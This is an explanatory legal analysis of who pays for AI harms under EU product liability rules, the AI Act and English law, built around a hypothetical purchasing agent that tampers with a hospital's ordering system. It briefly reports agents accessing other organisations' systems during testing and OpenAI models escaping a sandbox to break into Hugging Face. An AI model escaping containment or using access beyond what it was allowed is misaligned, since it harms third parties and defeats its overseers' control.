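The law is less clear when a large company gives away a model's weights. Supplying a product for free can still be commercial, and the company may hope to sell cloud services or attract customers. Many "open" models also restrict how people can use them, so they may not count as free and open-source software. Even if the company is liable, it could argue that it should not answer for defects that arose after people downloaded the model, because those copies had left its control.

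### Which countries have adopted the rules?

Member states had until December 9, 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and many were running late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

Germany met the deadline, as Hesse (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on the day the German law took effect. Austria probably missed it, since Januschewsky wrote five days earlier that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

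The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Until Austria legislates, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A victim who loses because existing law cannot be read in line with the directive might be able to claim damages from the Austrian state.

### What the AI Act adds

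The AI Act gives victims no general right to compensation. Its fines go to public authorities, so it works more like California's SB 53 than SB 243. In a civil case, it matters mainly because courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules.

An AI system that decides which emergency patients need treatment first is high-risk under the AI Act, so its provider must manage its risks, make human oversight possible and ensure that it logs its operation. If the provider ignored those duties and the system sent a dying patient to the back of the queue, the family could prove the breach, and the provider would then have to show that the system was not defective. The recitals specifically mention a product that lacks the logging equipment required by law. This is a good rule, because otherwise a company could benefit from keeping no records.

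However, the duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's June press release, *AI Act* (2026), announced its approval of measures to simplify the act, which postpone the duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, the family cannot use a breach of them to establish a presumption of defect. The delay may be longer for older systems, because the act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

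The delay probably hurts injured people less than it first appears. Several of the postponed duties concern hiring or credit, where the usual harm is discrimination or lost money, which the directive does not cover. Medical devices must meet other mandatory safety rules, and breaking those rules triggers the same presumption. Claimants can still rely on an obvious malfunction or on excessive difficulties of proof.

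Duties on developers of general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control. A claimant could try to use a breach of these duties in the same way, but the developer would argue that the duties address large-scale dangers, not individual injuries. Californian claimants face the same difficulty with SB 53.

### The proposal the Commission withdrew

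In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, alongside the product directive. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, the aim was to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for legal scholars, notes that victims could have asked for this disclosure before they sued. Courts would also have presumed part of the causal chain.

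In an AI case, that chain has two links. The defendant's carelessness must affect what the AI does or fails to do, and the AI's act or failure must cause the injury. The proposed presumption covered only the first link. Suppose a business ignored the instructions for supervising its agent, and the agent then did damage. If the victim proved that the business was careless and that this was reasonably likely to have influenced the agent, the court would have presumed that it did. The victim would still have had to prove that the agent's conduct caused the injury. For AI that was not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the first link was excessively difficult to prove.

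Unlike the product directive, the proposal would have covered careless deployers as well as manufacturers and allowed companies to bring claims. It would also have covered discrimination and lost income, which the directive does not, wherever national law already compensated for them.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI liability directive, saying it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Technology companies thought the product liability directive was enough, according to Euronews (2025). Parliament's internal market committee agreed in May, rejecting the proposal by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

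Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, told Euronews (2025) that the withdrawal would leave a "patchwork of 27 different national legal systems" that hurt start-ups and benefited only the largest companies. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), a commentary from the think tank CEPS, also warned that businesses would lose legal certainty. The proposal would have made the same two changes to all 27 systems, but national law would still have defined fault and determined which kinds of loss count.

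The German socialist Tiemo Wölken suspected that American pressure led the Commission to withdraw the proposal. He noted that the withdrawal followed a meeting between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and US Vice President JD Vance, and he sued the Commission over its lack of transparency, according to Euronews (2025). The timing is weak evidence of American pressure, since many governments and one of Parliament's own committees also disliked the proposal. In December 2025 the legal affairs committee voted 20 to 2 against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025).

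### Two plans for strict liability

Parliament had asked for much stronger rules in 2020, when it passed a resolution, also led by Voss, asking the Commission to make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. Victims would not have needed to prove fault or a defect, and operators could not have defended themselves by saying that the AI had acted autonomously.

In return, the resolution capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. Operators would have had to carry insurance. The caps would have made the risk easier to insure, but victims of the same accident would have had to share a single capped sum, so the plan would have compensated them poorly in a disaster.

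Bertolini revived the idea in a 2025 study that recommends strict liability for high-risk AI, with one operator responsible to the victim for each system. The operator would be the business that controls the system and profits from it, although Bertolini would also accept the AI Act's categories of provider and deployer. The operator could then recover its costs from others in the supply chain. Victims would not need to show who made which mistake, so they would have little need for disclosure orders or presumptions.

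| Approach | Who pays | What the victim must prove besides harm and causation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, and some importers and representatives | A defect | Applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | Anyone at fault | Fault, with help on causation | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Parliament's 2020 resolution | Operators of high-risk AI | Nothing more, up to a cap | The Commission proposed weaker rules |
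| Bertolini's plan | One operator for each high-risk system | Nothing more | Only a recommendation |

Bertolini thought keeping the AI Liability Directive as drafted would be even worse than withdrawing it, because courts would find it complicated and return to familiar national rules, while its existence would make a better law harder to pass. The withdrawal may therefore have helped supporters of strict liability, provided that something eventually replaces the directive.

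The case for the plan is that it would compensate people cheaply and predictably. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability made European companies invest more in safety, and Polinsky and Shavell found much the same for several American products. Having a single defendant would simplify lawsuits, but if that defendant is a small deployer without enough insurance, the victim could win easily and still collect little. The plan also depends on the list of high-risk uses, which can leave out a general-purpose agent that turns out to be dangerous.

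### The attempt to bring the rules back

AI agents revived the debate over new legislation in 2026. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) connects the renewed calls for legislation to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents reportedly gained access to other organisations' systems during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, maintained that the AI Act was sufficient.

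Parliament debated the subject on October 22. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new law that also covered the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, answered that Europe already had a full rulebook and needed less regulation.

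*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments for blocking the old proposal. Síkela also argued that the AI Act and the product directive already covered some of the same issues. In an interview published four days before the debate, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that fines punish companies without compensating anyone.

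Benifei is right about fines, but reviving the 2022 text would do little to help a company whose systems an escaped agent had broken into. The product directive excludes the claim because the company is not a human being, and perhaps also because nobody had yet put the agent on the market. The 2022 text would have let the company sue, but only if it could prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when the developer followed normal practice. Van Sparrentak's broader law could help the company if it didn't require proof of fault. Parliament can ask for such a law, but only the Commission can formally propose one, and in October the Commission was still defending its withdrawal of the 2022 text.

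### The hospital example in Germany and France

Suppose the incident happens in Germany, and the model and the agent both reached the market after the new rules began. The patient is a person with a physical injury, so the directive covers the claim. The developer made a component of the agent, and the patient can sue the developer without showing that its testing was poor.

The patient's best argument is that the agent obviously malfunctioned. Interfering with a stranger's ordering system during routine purchasing is similar to a bottle exploding on a table, and if the court agrees, it will presume a defect. It might not presume that the defect caused the injury, because few similar cases show what damage such a defect typically causes. The patient could get the agent's logs through a disclosure order and compare them with the hospital's records. If the logs were too hard to interpret, the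 patient would need to show only that the causal link was likely.

The model's developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw, but it would need to persuade the court to describe the flaw narrowly. It might also escape liability by blaming the agent's design, if whoever built the agent had instructed it to secure stock by any means available. It could not reduce the award because the hospital kept no reserve stock, since the directive does not let a third party's mistakes reduce what a manufacturer owes.

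If the wholesaler built the agent, it counts as a manufacturer, even though it never sold the agent. If it bought a finished product, the directive does not apply to it, and the patient would have to prove carelessness under German law.

The patient could therefore recover medical costs and lost earnings, plus compensation for pain where national law allows it. A health insurer that had already paid the medical bills could claim that amount back. The patient would be better off overall than in California, where the developer can still dispute whether its model is a product.

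The hospital cannot use the directive, because it is a business and its $5 million is lost revenue. It has to rely on national law, which varies by country. German law generally does not compensate income lost through someone's carelessness, unless that person interfered directly with the business. Tampering with its ordering system might qualify. French law has no general rule against such claims, so the hospital would mainly need to prove fault and causation. France also makes people liable without fault for damage done by things in their custody. If its courts applied this rule to software, which is not settled, the hospital could try to recover its $5 million from the wholesaler without proving carelessness.

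## How does English law assign liability for AI harms?

In England and Wales, someone injured by an AI system usually has to prove that somebody was careless. Parliament has passed no general law on liability for AI, so judges apply the ordinary rules of contract and negligence. A 1987 statute makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but it probably doesn't cover software on its own. Parliament has given the most protection to victims of self-driving cars, by requiring insurers to pay for their injuries even if nobody was at fault.

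### The Taskforce's statement

The main guide to how these rules apply is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on July 7, 2026. The statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce is a group of legal experts supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the most senior civil judge in England and Wales. LawtechUK, which runs the Taskforce, lists the drafters as Matthew Lavy, Richard Munden, Lucy McCormick, Iain Munro, Isabel Barter and Jacob Turner.

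The statement does not bind any court, but judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. The new statement's conclusions are optimistic about English law, but some caution is sensible because the Taskforce's job includes promoting the use of that law, as Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) explains.

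The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". *AI liability*, a detailed summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says the Taskforce thinks AI causes legal difficulty because its outputs are hard to predict from its inputs, its reasoning is hidden, and users have limited control over it. The definition is loose enough to cover an old-fashioned autopilot, but this matters little because no legal duty depends on it. California's SB 53, by contrast, needs an exact computing threshold because companies above it have duties that others don't.

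### Contract first, then negligence

The Taskforce expects contracts to decide most disputes between businesses that supply and use AI. A&O Shearman warns that companies building applications on other companies' models may end up in a "squeezed middle", where neither their customers nor the model developer will accept the risk of errors. Contracts generally can't take away claims by people who aren't party to them, and a 1977 statute stops businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by their negligence.

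Without a contract, most claimants would have to sue for negligence, which has the same basic elements in England as in California. The Taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence can't apply to AI. It expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

One of its examples is a radiologist who uses AI to read scans. The radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without the software. The software's developer may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. A radiologist could be negligent for using an unsuitable tool, failing to check its output, or not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

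The Taskforce thinks an application developer is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has already issued updates to reduce risks. That could discourage developers from fixing their products. A&O Shearman replies that withholding an update makes an accident more likely, and may itself be careless if the developer owes a duty anyway. The EU's revised product directive handles this better, because a manufacturer's responsibility there depends on whether it could have supplied an update, regardless of whether it has issued any before.

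### Developers of general-purpose models

The Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care over uses that were unforeseeable or that nobody had tested enough. Such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show the developer should have foreseen a particular one.

This protects developers less than it seems, since nobody is liable in negligence for unforeseeable harm. As in California, whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the risk.

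The more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does, according to Pinsent Masons' account of the Taskforce's statement. But the Taskforce also accepts that judges may find it hard to hold anyone liable for highly autonomous systems without developing the law. If no user was in control, the developer is the obvious company to sue, but the claimant must still show that it did something careless. The Rhode Island bills were meant to remove that requirement.

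Developers will rarely be liable for deliberate misuse. The Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger, for instance by releasing a model without suitable safeguards while knowing what harm it could do. English judges have recently been willing to consider such arguments. In *Begum v. Maran* (2021), a worker had fallen to his death at a shipbreaking yard in Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal allowed a claim to continue against a company involved in selling the ship for scrap, which allegedly knew that the ship would go to a dangerous yard there.

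The Taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer that knows some customers will commit crimes with its knives. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of AI could do far more damage. Unlike a knife manufacturer, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts.

### Can a company be liable for its AI as if it were an employee?

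English law does not make a company vicariously liable for its AI, because an AI system is not a legal person (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). Anat Lior's proposal to treat AI systems like employees would therefore probably need an act of Parliament. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

Some organisations have a similar responsibility under a separate rule, the "non-delegable duty", which requires them to make sure that care is taken even when someone else does the work. In *Woodland v. Essex County Council* (2013), a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson that an outside contractor had arranged. The Supreme Court held that the council could be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent, even if it had chosen the contractor carefully.

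The Taskforce applies this rule to a public hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step. It could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer under a 1978 statute.

That would help patients, who could sue a local public body instead of a foreign software company. But the liability may be less strict than it sounds, because the council in *Woodland* was responsible only for the contractor's negligence. If the tool's developer had also been careful, the patient might still lose. A judge might also decide that buying a tool isn't the same as handing over part of a patient's care. In *Davie v. New Merton Board Mills* (1959), an employer was not liable for a defective tool it had bought from a reputable supplier, even though the manufacturer had been negligent. Parliament later reversed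 that result, but only for employees.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *New tech, old law part 2* that non-delegable duties are rare, though they can also arise in prisons, care homes and schools. The Taskforce added this discussion after consulting on a draft in January and February 2026. It also added material on causation and on victims' own carelessness, and changed its approach to defamation, but its main conclusions stayed the same.

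### How would a claimant prove causation?

A claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The Taskforce suggests that experts could rerun an AI system with different inputs or safeguards to see what would have changed. If a company failed to keep records, a judge could draw conclusions against it or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. This gives companies a reason to keep logs, but claimants can rely on it less than on the EU rule, which presumes a defect when a defendant withholds evidence.

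The final statement also discusses "material contribution", which can help claimants when several wrongdoers cause one injury. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the claimant may only have to prove that each defendant contributed materially to the harm, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Suppose three companies carelessly let their purchasing agents hoard a scarce drug, and any two of them would have caused a shortage. Each could argue that the shortage would have happened without it, but under the material contribution approach, each might still be liable.

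Another exception is *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), in which workers developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords, then the highest court, let the workers win by proving that each employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce raises the possibility that a similar approach could apply where AI makes causation systematically impossible to prove. But judges have applied *Fairchild* narrowly, and a single unexplained output would probably not be enough for them to extend it.

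A victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages. In the Taskforce's example, someone follows an AI-planned driving route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists.

### False statements by chatbots

If a customer relies on a chatbot's false answer, the business that presents the chatbot as speaking for it is the party most likely to be liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's false answer. The Taskforce thinks the developer of the underlying model would probably not count as having made the statement. A business can reduce its risk by telling customers that an AI writes the answers and that nobody checks them.

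Fraud is harder to prove because a human must have known the statement was false, or not cared whether it was true. That person need not have read the message, but must have been sufficiently involved in setting up the chatbot. English law has nothing like Rhode Island's proposed presumption about a model's state of mind.

On defamation, the draft distinguished between people who create a statement and people who pass it on, a distinction that fits badly when software writes the statement. In the final version, the question is whether a company "participated in, or authorised" publication. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin say even a model developer might have done so if it could have stopped further publication and didn't.

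### Does the 1987 Act cover software?

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, an injured person can sue the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. The test for a defect is much the same as the EU's. The Act also covers damage to private property, but not to property that businesses use.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines products as goods or electricity, which leaves the position of software uncertain. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks the Act generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product, but no English court has settled the point. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in a British case that downloaded software could count as goods, but the case concerned a different law, on sales agents, so it gives claimants only limited help. It is hard to see why a patient's rights should depend on how the AI was supplied, but as things stand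 they probably do. A patient could probably use the Act if faulty AI inside a surgical robot caused an injury, but not if the same AI gave bad instructions to a surgeon through a website.

In July 2025 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, published a discussion paper on AI and the law. The paper made no formal proposals but raised the idea of giving some AI systems legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. The Commission also announced a review of product liability. By December it considered the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", as Wiggin's *Product Liability* reports.

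The Law Commission's *Product liability* page sets out the provisional proposals, on which it is consulting until January 14, 2027. They include:

- treating software and AI systems as products, however a company supplies them;
- making online marketplaces and manufacturers' UK representatives potentially liable;
- presuming a defect, unless the defendant disproves it, in cases with exceptional problems of evidence;
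- compensating people for destroyed or corrupted data.

The Law Commission's main proposals resemble the EU's new rules. Claimants would still need to prove a defect, and none of the proposals would compensate a business for lost revenue. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament would then need to legislate. Northern Ireland was due to adopt the EU directive by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so for some years a person in Belfast may have a claim over faulty software that a person in London would not.

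### Could the rules for self-driving cars work for other AI?

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim under ordinary law, such as the manufacturer.

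If a self-driving car hits a cyclist because of a software fault, the cyclist doesn't need to hire an expert on neural networks. The car's insurer hires one if it thinks the manufacturer should pay. The insurer is better able to do this because it can afford a long lawsuit and may see the same fault in many accidents.

The second claim is the weak one, because the insurer can't recover anything if the manufacturer was careful and the 1987 Act doesn't cover the software. Policyholders then bear the cost. Bevan (2019), in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, agreed that the Act's application to these cars' software needed review, and inferred that insurers' claims were the main concern. Until the Act's coverage of software is settled, the scheme compensates victims well but may give software developers too little reason to prevent accidents.

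Something similar could work for delivery drones or hospital robots, which have identifiable owners and cause injuries that are easy to see. It would be harder to apply to software agents. Drivers already had to buy insurance before 2018, and an industry fund pays many victims of uninsured drivers. Businesses that use AI agents have no equivalent duty, and American insurers, at least, have been excluding AI from ordinary policies. An agent can also harm people without anyone knowing which agent did it. Parliament would have to create the insurance market as well as the right to payment.

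### *Rylands v. Fletcher* and escaped AI

English law has an old strict liability rule for dangerous things that escape. John Rylands built a reservoir for his cotton mill in Lancashire, above old, poorly filled mine shafts. In 1860 and 1861, water escaped through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands was liable even though he did not know that the shafts led there. Lord Blackburn's rule was that someone who brings onto land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at their peril.

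UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares this with an incident in July 2026. Two OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment through an unknown flaw in its software and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for answers to problems OpenAI had set them. If a similar case arose between two English companies, the developer could argue, like Rylands, that it didn't know about the flaw.

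The modern rule is much narrower than Blackburn's words. In *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery polluted a water company's borehole. The tannery won because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage when the solvent was spilled. In *Transco v. Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined the rule to unusual uses of land that harm someone else's land, and said it doesn't cover personal injury.

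An older case, *Weller v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), is even closer to a case of escaped AI. A virus allegedly escaped from a laboratory and infected cattle, which led the local markets to close. Auctioneers sued for lost income in negligence and under *Rylands*, but both claims failed because the escape had not damaged their property.

The Taskforce concludes that people who develop or run AI are not usually liable to strangers without fault, which leaves little room for reviving *Rylands*. According to UK Human Rights Blog, there is a case for a new strict liability rule, but judges are unlikely to create one because victims of most reported incidents could sue for negligence. Those claims could still fail, and the same post acknowledges that OpenAI may not have been negligent in July. Later escapes will be easier to foresee, so their victims should have a stronger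 case.

### Is existing law enough?

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and says it will leave some people without redress. Many of its examples, such as sexual deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners, are quite different from the accidents that the Taskforce considered. But the committee and the Taskforce disagree directly about contracts, which the Taskforce sees as the main way to divide the cost of AI harms between businesses. The committee thinks developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to less powerful deployers.

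The committee has the better argument where a developer can dictate terms. A victim could still sue the developer, but if the developer owed no duty of care, the only defendant might be a small deployer that can't afford to pay damages. The Taskforce's approach suits large companies that negotiate as equals.

Some of the wider disagreement comes from different ideas of what "enough" means. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* points out that the Taskforce set out to explain the law, not to propose reforms. The Taskforce is probably right that judges could decide almost any AI case using existing principles, but they would often decide that nobody owes the injured person compensation. Case law also adapts only as courts decide cases, and very few about AI have reached English courts.

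Ministers do not seem satisfied with how existing law deals with insecure software. In the October 2026 budget, they promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", according to *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026). They have not said whether victims could sue.

### The hospital example in England

If the incident happened in England, the patient would probably sue the wholesaler first. The Taskforce expects careless users to be liable, and running an agent without proper limits or supervision is careless. The wholesaler would argue that it could not have foreseen an injury to a patient in a hospital it had no dealings with. If it had deleted the agent's logs, the judge could draw conclusions against it.

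A claim against the developer would be harder, because the patient would have as much trouble proving foreseeability and fault as in California. The 1987 Act probably wouldn't help, because the agent is only software. The patient is therefore worse off than in Germany, where the new product rules cover the agent. If Parliament adopted the Law Commission's proposals, most of that difference would disappear.

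The hospital's non-delegable duty doesn't help the patient either, because the hospital never delegated any part of the patient's care to the agent. If the hospital had used the agent to order its own drugs, the patient could argue that the hospital was responsible for any negligence by the agent's developer. The hospital could also be liable for its own negligence if it had kept unreasonably little of the drug in stock.

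The hospital would struggle to recover its $5 million in lost revenue by suing for negligence, because the loss looks similar to one that a steel factory couldn't recover in *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973). Contractors had carelessly cut the factory's power. The factory recovered £368 for metal ruined in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal, but not the £1,767 it lost because it couldn't process any more until the power returned.

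Trespass to goods may be a better claim, because it concerns direct interference with someone's property. In *Al-Masarir v. Saudi Arabia* (2026), the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable for infecting a critic's phones with spyware. Tampering with the hospital's computers looks similar, and if the claim succeeded, the hospital could try to recover its lost revenue. But Saudi Arabia acted deliberately, and UK Human Rights Blog identifies no case about unintentional access to a database. The hospital would also have to persuade a judge to treat the agent's act as the wholesaler's own, although the wholesaler never told the agent to access the hospital's system.
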